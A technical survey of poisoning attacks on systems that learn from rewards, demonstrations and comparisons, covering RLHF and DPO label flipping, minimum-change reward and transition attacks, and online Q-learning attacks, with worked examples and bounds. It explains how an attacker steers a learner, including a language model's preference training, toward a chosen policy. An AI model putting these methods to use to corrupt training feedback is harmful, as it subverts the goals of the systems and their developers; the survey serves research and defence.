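# Poisoning Attacks on Systems That Learn from Rewards, Demonstrations and Preferences

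## How reward learners work and where an attacker can interfere

A poisoning attack deliberately changes the material a machine-learning system learns from in order to change what it learns. The earliest cases in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, involve security software, namely a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Reward learners became targets later. They learn their behaviour from feedback, which may be numerical rewards, demonstrations of a task, or judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They include robots, systems that rank news and advertisements, and chatbots that run on large language models. Much of the feedback comes from sources the developer doesn't control, including users' clicks, hired annotators and public datasets. An attacker who can alter some of it can change what the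 system does without changing its code.

### The task as a Markov decision process

The standard description of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. A version with only two room conditions is small enough to work out by hand.

At each step the room is in one of two states, cold or comfortable, and the thermostat picks an action, heater on or heater off. The transitions give the probability of each next state for each state and action. In this toy room they are certain, since "on" makes the room comfortable by the next step and "off" makes it cold. The reward is 1 for every step that begins in a comfortable room and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward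 of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always on" is a policy; so is "on when cold, off when comfortable". The value of a policy π in state s is the total discounted reward it collects, on average, from there onwards:

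$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is *a* and the policy chooses every action after that. In a comfortable room, "always on" earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In a cold room it earns nothing in the first step and then the same rewards one step later, so its value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving the heater off for one step in the cold room and then returning to "always on" earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so "on" is the better action. A policy is optimal when, in every state, no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes.

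One more quantity does a lot of work in the theory of poisoning. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

From a cold start, "always on" has an occupancy of 0.1 on the pair (cold, on) and 0.9 on (comfortable, on). Multiply each by its reward and add, and the result is 0.9, which is the value 9 times (1 − γ). The same identity holds for any policy:

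$$(1-\gamma)\,V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

A policy's value is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy and the transitions. Altering the rewards does not change the weights, so it is easy to calculate how each alteration affects each policy's value. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, use this sum as a policy's "score" throughout their analysis.

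### Learning from rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

The simplest reward learner takes the rewards as given and looks for the policy with the highest value. It may be an offline planner, which receives the whole MDP, including its rewards and transitions, and computes an optimal policy. It may also be an online learner, which starts without knowing the rewards or transitions and learns about them by taking an action, receiving a reward, moving to a new state and adjusting. Language models are now trained this way too, on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

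Suppose someone adds a bonus of 1 to the thermostat's reward whenever it chooses "off". "Always off" now earns 10 from the cold room, while switching on for one step and then returning to "off" earns 9.9. The planner calculates correctly, but the room stays cold. Any bonus above 0.9 has this effect, because switching on gains only one comfortable step, which has a discounted value of 0.9.

Often nobody can write the reward down, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow common practice and write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. The value of a policy is then $w^\top \mu_\pi$, where the feature counts $\mu_\pi$ are the average discounted totals of each feature along the policy's trajectories.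 Many IRL algorithms search for a policy whose feature counts match those of the demonstrations.

Each demonstrated action also yields an inequality. If the expert chose "on" in the cold room, "on" must have had at least as high a Q-value as "off", so comfort carries at least as much reward as cold. A demonstration of "off" in the same room implies the opposite, so altering a single demonstration can reverse the inference.

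The inequalities never fully determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so it fits any demonstration. An IRL algorithm therefore needs another rule to choose among the candidate rewards. Which demonstrations it receives can also matter more than how many. Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, that an expert crosses to reach a goal. One demonstrated path is consistent with both colours being equally bad, but another, starting from the top right cell, narrows down the reward as much as the complete policy would.

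People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, and developers of language models make heavy use of such comparisons. The usual statistical link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt *x* and two answers,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

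Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that is one unit ahead wins 73% of comparisons, and one that is two units ahead wins 88%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these percentages unchanged.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well:

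$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The last term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and β sets the penalty's strength. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode normally ends after that one action. Lambert notes a bigger difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is that the reward in RLHF is an estimate rather than a fixed part of the environment. Anyone who corrupts the comparisons used to estimate it therefore corrupts the goal itself.

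Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry subtracts two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy directly:

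$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A comparison has more weight the more strongly it contradicts the model's current ranking, which Rafailov and colleagues found important for stable training. This also gives a reversed label more weight than an honest one when the model already ranks the pair correctly. If the model places the better answer two units ahead, an honest comparison gets a weight of 0.12, and the same comparison with its label reversed gets 0.88. The loss used to fit an RLHF reward model has the same form, so it shares this property.

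### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what they know, what they want and how their total tampering is measured. Poisoning results are hard to compare without one, because a small change to any of these assumptions can make an impossible attack easy.

An attacker targeting a learner that receives rewards may corrupt the rewards, the agent's actions on their way to the environment, or the transitions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists published attacks through each of these channels. Rakhsha and colleagues note that in inventory management, market supply and demand drive the state, so a market participant could more naturally interfere with transitions than with rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a practical example of reward tampering, in which the agent trains on a simulator from an untrusted source.

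An attacker can poison a learner that receives comparisons by flipping labels, which reverses the recorded answers of existing comparisons, or by injecting new comparisons. Injection can be much more powerful, because flips are limited to pairs that somebody else picked. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume, generously to the attacker, that for any difference in features the attacker can produce two behaviours that differ by exactly that much. For real text, this is at best approximately true.

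Attackers range from white-box, with full knowledge of the learner and its environment, to black-box, who can only interact with them and observe. Most of the theory assumes an attacker near the white-box end. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every reward and transition, though not the algorithm the agent uses. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong but defends them as a way to test a system against the worst case. Under these assumptions, a proof that an attack fails is more impressive than a proof that it succeeds, because an attacker who knew less would also fail.

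An attacker tries either to make the victim adopt a particular target policy or simply to harm its performance. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and most of the other work here study the first goal. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who force no specific policy on the victim. For a planner, Rakhsha and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target policy's score beats that of every other deterministic policy by at least a margin ε. For an online learner, which may never settle on one policy, they measure the share of steps on which its action differs from the target policy's. Nika and colleagues instead use ε for the distance from the target policy that the attacker will tolerate, so a larger ε makes the attacker's job harder in Rakhsha's paper and easier in Nika's.

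Measures of an attack's size vary even more. They include the largest change to any single reward, the sum of all changes, the number of added comparisons, and the share of time steps at which the learner receives a corrupted reward. The thermostat shows why the choice matters. A bonus of 1 for "off" and a penalty of 1 for "on" both make "always off" optimal, and each changes two entries in the reward table by 1. Against an online learner, however, the two attacks can differ in size. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* adds up $|r - \hat r|$, the gap between the true and the altered reward, over every step of training. The bonus adds 1 to this total whenever the learner chooses "off", while the penalty adds 1 only when the learner tries "on".

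An attacker can do more harm than random noise by concentrating on one topic. Comparisons are noisy even without an attack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements on which two reasonable annotators may disagree, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving the weaker answer some chance of winning. Additional random errors do limited harm. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a tenth of all labels are flipped at random. A still wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead is clear with enough data. An attacker who can flip the same number of labels can choose them all from one topic. If that topic makes up a tenth of the data, A's share there falls to 20%, and more data of the same composition only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

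Honest annotators can share a bias that does not average out. For example, the same textbook notes that they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A defence that assumes honest errors are independent can mistake a shared bias for an attack, or the reverse.

Poisoning happens during training. NIST distinguishes it from attacks on a deployed system, such as evasion, in which the attacker alters an input without changing the model, for instance by adding noise to a camera image so that a trained policy takes a bad action. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents it to the deployed system. The distinction is less clear for in-context reinforcement learning, where a trained network adapts to a new task from the record of its own recent actions and rewards, so an attacker can poison its learning after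 training has ended. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies this case, in which corrupted rewards reach the network at test time.

### Policy teaching and machine teaching

Work on changing an agent's rewards to obtain a chosen policy began with benign purposes. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the examples of a teacher who hands out gold stars for good homework and parents who offer more television to a child who comes home straight after school. In what they call policy teaching, an "interested party" cannot dictate the agent's actions but can add an extra reward Δ(s) to each state, so that the agent plans for R + Δ instead of its original reward R. The extra reward may never be negative, and its expected total may not exceed a fixed limit.

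If the interested party wants whichever policy serves them best, finding it within the limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. If they have already picked the policy, they can find the smallest incentives that induce it with a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve routinely. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives that program, which includes a small margin so that the agent strictly prefers the chosen policy.

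They also considered the case where the interested party does not know the agent's reward function. The party guesses one, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, watches what the agent does, and discards every reward function that the response rules out. The size of an incentive matters as well as its direction, since one that is too small will not change the agent's behavior. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) developed the method further and tested it on a simulated advertising network.

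Machine teaching is the more general problem of finding the smallest training set that leads a given learner to a given result. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where items below the threshold are negative and items above it are positive. To locate the threshold within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples, or about 10 if it can choose which items to have labeled. A teacher who already knows the threshold can teach it at any precision with two examples, a negative item just below it and a positive item just above.

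The teacher must know how the student learns, though. A single example on the line y = θx teaches the slope to an ordinary least-squares learner. A learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero, such as ridge regression, gets the slope wrong from that example, so the teacher must exaggerate the example by the right amount to compensate. A poisoner with white-box knowledge of the learner can tailor its examples in the same way.

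This optimisation is the same whether or not the teacher means well. Zhu and colleagues list training-set poisoning as a special case of machine teaching, with the attacker as teacher and the victim as unsuspecting student. Rakhsha and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, call the two formulations mathematically equivalent. The constraints differ, however. An attacker wants to stay unnoticed, which is one reason to keep the changes small, and need not respect a ban on punishments. Under Zhang and Parkes's rules, the thermostat's teacher could offer rewards for a cold room but could never penalise "on", even though the penalty would no longer have to be applied once the learner complied.

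## Making a chosen policy optimal with the smallest change in rewards

An attacker who can set rewards freely can teach a learner any policy, for instance by giving a reward of 1 for the actions that policy takes and 0 for all others. But anyone who looked at the rewards would notice. Most research on targeted attacks therefore starts with the harder problem of teaching the target policy while changing the true rewards as little as possible.

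Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact statement of it. The attacker knows the true rewards r and the transitions, picks a target policy π† and a margin ε, and looks for altered rewards r̂ that solve

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \|\hat r - r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger} \ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \epsilon \quad \text{for every deterministic policy } \pi \neq \pi_\dagger$$

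Here $\hat\rho^{\,\pi}$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under the altered rewards, and $d^\pi(s)$, used below, is the policy's total occupancy of state $s$. The Euclidean norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The margin rules out ties, which the learner might break in favor of another policy. It also ensures that a smallest attack exists, because if the target policy only had to be strictly better, the attacker could always make the attack slightly smaller.

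### One state, two actions

Suppose there is a single state with two actions whose true rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. With only one state, a policy's score is the reward of its action. The attacker wants the learner to choose the second action with a margin of 0.1. The second action's reward is 0.4 lower than the first's, so the attacker has to change the difference between the two rewards by 0.5.

Suppose the attacker lowers the first reward by x and raises the second by 0.5 − x. The squared Euclidean norm of the change is x² + (0.5 − x)², which is smallest at x = 0.25, where its derivative, 4x − 1, is zero. The altered rewards are therefore 0.75 and 0.85, and the norm of the change is √0.125 ≈ 0.35. The learner now takes the second action, with an estimated reward of 0.85, but it earns 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it would have earned from the first.

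Raising only the second reward, by 0.5, would also work, with a Euclidean norm of 0.5. If the size of the change is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, every split has the same size, 0.5. If it is measured by the largest single change, the even split is again the smallest, at 0.25. Whichever measure the attacker uses, the altered gap is exactly 0.1, because a wider gap would require larger changes. Banihashem and colleagues base their defence on this fact.

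### Why only single deviations matter

A task with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and the target policy must outperform all the others, so the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions, four states give 15 constraints and a hundred states give more than 10³⁰, which is too many to write down.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, proved that the attacker can ignore nearly all of them. It is enough for the target policy to beat its neighbours, meaning the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, by the margin ε. There are only |S| × (|A| − 1) of these, so 4 in the small task and 100 in the large one. The proof, which Rakhsha and colleagues set out in full in the longer journal version, rests on an identity that links the scores of any two policies:

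$$\rho^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi'} = \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big]$$

The gap between π and π′ is the loss from taking the action of π′ once and then returning to π, summed over the states that π′ visits.

Suppose the target policy is better than every neighbour. For a neighbour that differs from it only in state s, the sum has one non-zero term, so the target's action in s must have a higher Q-value than the neighbour's action. This holds for every state and every other action, so the target is the unique best policy.

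The target must also beat distant policies by the full margin ε. Beating its neighbours by ε is enough, because its strongest competitor is always a neighbour. Take a policy that differs from the target in five states. The target scores higher, so the identity with the roles reversed implies that this policy would gain by switching to the target's action in at least one of those states. After that switch, it differs in four states and scores at least as well as before. Repeating the step leads to a neighbour, which differs from the target in one state and scores at least as high as the original policy. The target beats this neighbour by at least ε, so it beats the original policy by at least ε too.

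The argument assumes that every policy sometimes visits every state, which isn't true of the thermostat. If the room starts cold and the thermostat never switches on, the room never becomes comfortable, so the policy's score doesn't depend on what it would do in a comfortable room. No change in rewards can create a margin between two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches.

When the assumption holds, the problem is easy to solve. Changing the rewards does not change the visiting shares $d^\pi$, so each constraint is linear in the unknown rewards. The attacker only has to find the reward vector nearest to $r$ that satisfies all the constraints. This vector always exists and is unique.

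### Poisoning a logged dataset

Many learners work from a log of past experience instead of a reward table. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who can edit only the rewards in such a log. The first victim it considers estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for the estimated task. The attacker has the log and knows this procedure.

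Ma and colleagues place the margin on Q-values, so in every state the target action's Q-value must exceed that of every other action by ε. This avoids any assumption about which states a policy visits. The attack is then always possible, provided that each state-action pair appears in the log at least once. To prove it, they give every target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0. Every state is then worth ε, and since a Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, the rewards must be (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. This solution ignores the true rewards and may be expensive. The cheapest one satisfies

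$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\; n_{\min}^{1/p} \ \le\ \|\hat r - r\|_p \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\; T^{1/p}$$

T is the number of records, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. The exponent p determines whether the change in rewards is measured by the sum of all changes (p = 1), the Euclidean norm (p = 2) or the largest single change (p = ∞). Δ is the target policy's largest shortfall in any state on the clean log, or zero if no shortfall is positive. The shortfall in a state is the highest Q-value among the other actions, minus the target action's Q-value, plus ε.

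The factor ½ comes from the same even split as in the two-action example. The attacker can close the gap by raising the Q-values of target actions by Δ/2 and lowering the others by Δ/2. Changing every Q-value by at most some amount requires changing each reward by at most 1 + γ times that amount, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, at least one Q-value must change by at least Δ/2, which requires changing some reward by at least 1 − γ times as much.

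In the two-action example, Δ is 0.5 and each action has one record. If the learner chooses only once, so that γ = 0, the bounds on the smallest Euclidean change in rewards are 0.25 and 0.35, and the upper bound is exact. With γ = 0.9, the smallest change is still 0.35 because both actions lead back to the same state, but the bounds widen to 0.025 and 0.67. The bounds are therefore very loose for far-sighted learners.

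The lower bound shrinks as γ grows because a far-sighted learner counts an altered reward every time it expects to collect it. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, the learner had to cross a grid to a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each white cell and 10 for each grey cell, and the attacker wanted it to take a shorter route through the grey. The attacker's change to the rewards had a Euclidean norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. When Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of changes instead, they only had to raise the reward for choosing "up" in the goal cell by 3.27. The learner stays in that cell for ever once it arrives, so it could collect the bonus repeatedly, and arriving sooner outweighed two penalties of 10.

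The smallest experiment by Ma and colleagues had two states, with a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for moving to the other state. The attacker's target policy was to always move, with a margin of 1 and γ = 0.9. The best attack on a four-record log swapped the two rewards, a change of 2 in Euclidean norm. They also tried reward shaping on the same log, a standard way to speed up learning without changing the best policy. The learner finished in one iteration and still stayed put, so a large change to the rewards can leave behaviour unchanged.

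The second victim was a linear-quadratic regulator, a type of controller for systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and the control signal, plus noise. Each step incurs a quadratic loss, and the best control a is a linear rule in the state s, a = Ks + k. An attacker can therefore target only a rule that would be optimal under some quadratic loss. The test case was a simulated vehicle that should drive to the origin. Its training data were 400 logged steps of random driving. The attacker wanted it to stop at (0, 1) instead, and it did, apart from wobbles due to noise. The poisoning left the matrix K almost unchanged but moved the constant push k from roughly zero to 1.35 in one direction.

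That attack changed the rewards by 0.73 in Euclidean norm, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. Such ratios are misleading, because adding 100 to every reward would make the attack look far smaller without changing the best policy or the size of the attack. The number of altered rewards is more informative. When Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of changes, they had to alter only 10 of the 400 rewards, by an average of about 0.5. The true minimum for the vehicle may be lower still, because they made the problem tractable by solving a stricter convex version.

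### Changing rewards, transitions or both

Rakhsha and colleagues derive bounds from the neighbour policies themselves. For each action a that the target would not take in state s, they define

$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \rho^{\pi_\dagger} + \epsilon}{d^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right\}$$

where π†{s;a} is the neighbour that takes a in state s and otherwise follows the target. The numerator is the amount by which the neighbour's score has to fall. Cutting the reward for a in state s by 1 lowers that score by the share of time the neighbour spends in s, which is the denominator. So χ is the cut that would defeat this neighbour if the attacker touched no other reward. For a learner that maximises its average reward per step, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that

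$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max_{s,a}\chi_\epsilon(s,a) \ \le\ \|\hat r - r\|_p \ \le\ \|\chi_\epsilon\|_p$$

The upper bound is the cost of making all these cuts while leaving the target's own rewards alone. The coefficient α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. It is 1 when all pairs have the same next-state probabilities. It is 0 when two pairs have no next states in common, and the lower bound is then 0 too. In the two-action example χ is 0.5 and α is 1, so the bounds are 0.25 and 0.5. The cost equals the lower bound if it is measured by the largest change in reward, and the upper bound if it is measured by the sum of the changes.

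An attacker may be able to interfere with transitions as well. The journal version puts a price $C_r$ on each unit of reward change and $C_p$ on each unit of change in transition probabilities, and it covers discounted learners too. The joint attack then costs

$$\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta\alpha}{2/C_r + \gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(V)/C_p}\,\max_{s,a}\chi_0(s,a) \ \le\ \text{cost} \ \le\ \big\|\,C_p\,G + C_r(\chi_\beta - F)\,\big\|_p$$

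On the left, χ₀ is χ without a margin, and δ is the fraction of every original transition probability that the attacker must leave in place, so that every possible transition remains possible. The span sp(V) is the difference in value between the best and worst states under the target policy. When the span is larger, the attacker can do more damage by sending the agent to a bad state, so the guaranteed minimum cost is lower.

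The right-hand side measures how much a particular two-stage attack changes the rewards and transitions. For each unwanted action, the attacker first moves probability from the most valuable next states to the worst one. G is the total probability moved, and F is the resulting fall in the action's Q-value. The attacker then cuts the action's reward to make up the rest of the required fall, $\chi_\beta$. The margin β in $\chi_\beta$ is larger than ε because changing the transitions also changes how often the neighbour visits the state. β depends on how long the target policy can take to get from one state to another.

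Moving a unit of probability from one destination to another adds $2C_p$ to the attack cost, half for the removal and half for the addition, and lowers the Q-value by γ times the difference in value between the two destinations. Cutting the reward by 1 adds $C_r$ and lowers the Q-value by 1. The experiments use $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and γ = 0.99, so moving probability has the lower attack cost for the same drop in Q-value when the destinations differ in value by more than about 0.67.

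An attacker who can change only the transitions may have no way to succeed. For example, if all rewards are equal, every policy earns the same wherever its actions lead. Rakhsha and colleagues mainly tested the attacks on a chain of four states with two actions, left and right, and a target policy of always going right. An action works as intended 90% of the time and otherwise lands the agent in a random state. Changing rewards could always force the target policy, but a larger margin required larger changes. Forcing it by changing transitions alone became impossible above a margin of 0.85 for the average-reward learner and 0.75 for the discounted one. Changing both could require much smaller changes overall than changing either alone. A navigation task with nine states gave the same pattern.

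The chain also shows how loose the reward-only bounds can be. Any two of its state-action pairs share at least the 10% chance of a random jump, and some share only that, so α is 0.1. When the size of the attack is measured as the largest change to any reward, the upper bound is 20 times the lower one.

Run times in the journal version show what the mathematics predicts about difficulty:

| What the attacker changes | Always possible? | Time, 4 states | Time, 100 states |
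|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Yes | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | No | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Both | Yes | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |
| Both, except for the target's own actions | Yes | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |

Once transitions can change, the visiting shares become unknowns that multiply other unknowns, and the problem is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues solve the second and third cases only approximately, by searching from many starting points, so attacks with smaller changes may exist. The fourth case is convex again because the target policy's own values stay fixed and the attacker can treat each unwanted action separately. Against a planner, it requires a larger change (0.5 instead of 0.35 in the two-action example), but against a learner still in training, the attacker can stop making changes once the learner follows the target policy.

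Later attacks do not require white-box knowledge of the environment, because the attacker learns by interacting with it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists several of these attacks.

### A designer who only wants to rule things out

The same tools can serve someone who wants an agent to behave safely. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, consider a designer who has no particular policy in mind but wants the agent never to take certain forbidden actions, such as stepping to the edge of a cliff. A policy is admissible if it takes no forbidden action in any state it visits. The designer wants to change the rewards little and also wants the agent to do well under the original ones:

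$$\min_{\hat r}\ \max_{\pi}\ \|\hat r - r\|_2 - \lambda\,\rho^{\pi}$$

Here λ sets the weight on performance, and $\rho^\pi$ is the score of π under the true rewards. The agent might adopt any policy whose score under r̂ is within ε of the best, so the maximum is taken over all such policies, and all of them must be admissible.

Consider the two-action example with a third action added, whose true reward is 0.9. For an attacker who wants to make the 0.6 action optimal, the smallest change lowers the other two rewards to 0.8 and raises the target's reward to 0.9, a Euclidean distance of 0.37 from the true rewards. A designer who only wants to rule out the 1.0 action can teach the 0.9 action instead by swapping those two rewards, a distance of 0.14.

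With more ways to succeed, the designer might seem to have the easier problem, and the solution is indeed never more expensive than forcing one given admissible policy. Finding it is much harder. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any constant c between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell tasks in which the smallest sufficient change is at most ξ from tasks in which it exceeds

$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-c}}$$

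So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within that factor of the best one. With 10,000 state-action pairs and c close to 0, the factor is nearly 100. The result holds when the designer ignores performance (λ = 0), and for any fixed discount factor and margin. The proof turns a classic hard problem, covering each element of a set exactly once with given groups of three, into a reward-design problem.

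The difficulty is in choosing among admissible policies. The reward functions that teach a given policy form a convex region, but the union of the regions for different policies is not convex. Suppose one action is forbidden and two are allowed. Rewards of 0.6 for the forbidden action and 1 and 0 for the allowed ones are safe, and so are 0.6, 0 and 1. Their average, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, teaches the forbidden action. An algorithm therefore has to choose which policy to teach rather than simply descend from one solution to another, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states.

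The problem becomes easy when actions have no effect on the next state. The designer can then treat each state separately and teach the admissible action with the highest immediate reward. The best change lowers every competing reward above a certain threshold to that threshold, and raises the taught action's reward to the threshold plus ε divided by the share of time spent in the state. In the original two-action example with the first action forbidden, the formula gives a threshold of 0.75 and rewards of 0.75 and 0.85, the same numbers as the attacker's.

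For general tasks, Banihashem and colleagues simplify the problem to choosing one admissible policy and forcing it. They bound the sum of the reward change and λ times the loss in performance, using the gap Δ between the scores of the best policy and the best admissible policy. This sum is at least (λ + (1 − γ)/2)Δ and at most (λ + 1/d)Δ + (ε/d)√(|S|·|A|), where d is the smallest positive share of time that any policy spends in a state. A single rarely visited state can therefore make the upper bound very loose.

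The practical algorithm is a local search. It starts from the best admissible policy, forbids one of that policy's actions, and checks whether the best remaining policy gives a lower total. If so, it moves to that policy and repeats. The result is never worse than the starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to be close to the optimum.

They tested the search on three small grids. On the grid with a cliff, the search kept the best admissible policy, which had an objective value of 1.59 (lower is better). A rival method, which looks for a policy that can be taught with a small change in rewards, scored 3.93, and its agent moved back and forth forever between the starting cell and the one below it. On a grid where the agent should keep off the grass, the search found a policy that scored 7.92, compared with 9.46 for the best admissible policy and 17.26 for the rival method.

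In the last grid, the designer had to keep the agent away from a goal with a reward of 50 and could steer it to a goal worth 10 or one worth 5. The search chose the goal worth 5, with an objective value of 3.82, against 14.96 for the best admissible policy. Steering the agent to the goal worth 10 would have required much larger reward changes, because the route there passes close to the forbidden goal.

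## Poisoning rewards while the learner is still learning

An online learner generates its data as it learns, whereas a reward table or a log is complete before an attack begins. An attacker who sits between the learner and its environment can therefore alter only the rewards for actions the learner tries, in the order it tries them. This limits the attacker because the learner can't learn anything from rewards about a state it never visits. But each altered reward also influences which states the learner visits next, so the attacker can steer it.

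### A limit on each change

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an attack on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after every step:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s_{t+1},a')\Big)$$

The learning rate α is the weight of the newest experience, and δ is the attacker's change to the reward. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but a fixed share of the time it explores at random. The attacker sees the whole table, knows the environment, and may raise or lower each reward by at most B. It may care about the learner's actions in only a few "target states". The attack is measured by the number of steps on which the table does not match the target policy, and it is feasible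 if the expected number is finite.

Suppose the attacker adds B to every reward for ever. Every Q-value then rises by B(1 + γ + γ² + …) = B/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues proved that no sequence of changes can do more in the long run: each entry ends up within B/(1 − γ) of its correct value, provided that the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. By raising one entry and lowering another, the attacker can therefore close a gap of at most 2B/(1 − γ). Let g be the smallest gap in any state between the best action and the runner-up, and G the largest gap that the target policy has to overcome. Three thresholds follow:

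| Limit on each change | Result |
|---|---|
| B below (1 − γ)g/2 | The learner ends up with the optimal policy |
| B below (1 − γ)G/2 | The attacker cannot keep the target policy in place |
| B above (1 + γ)G/2 | An attack is feasible |

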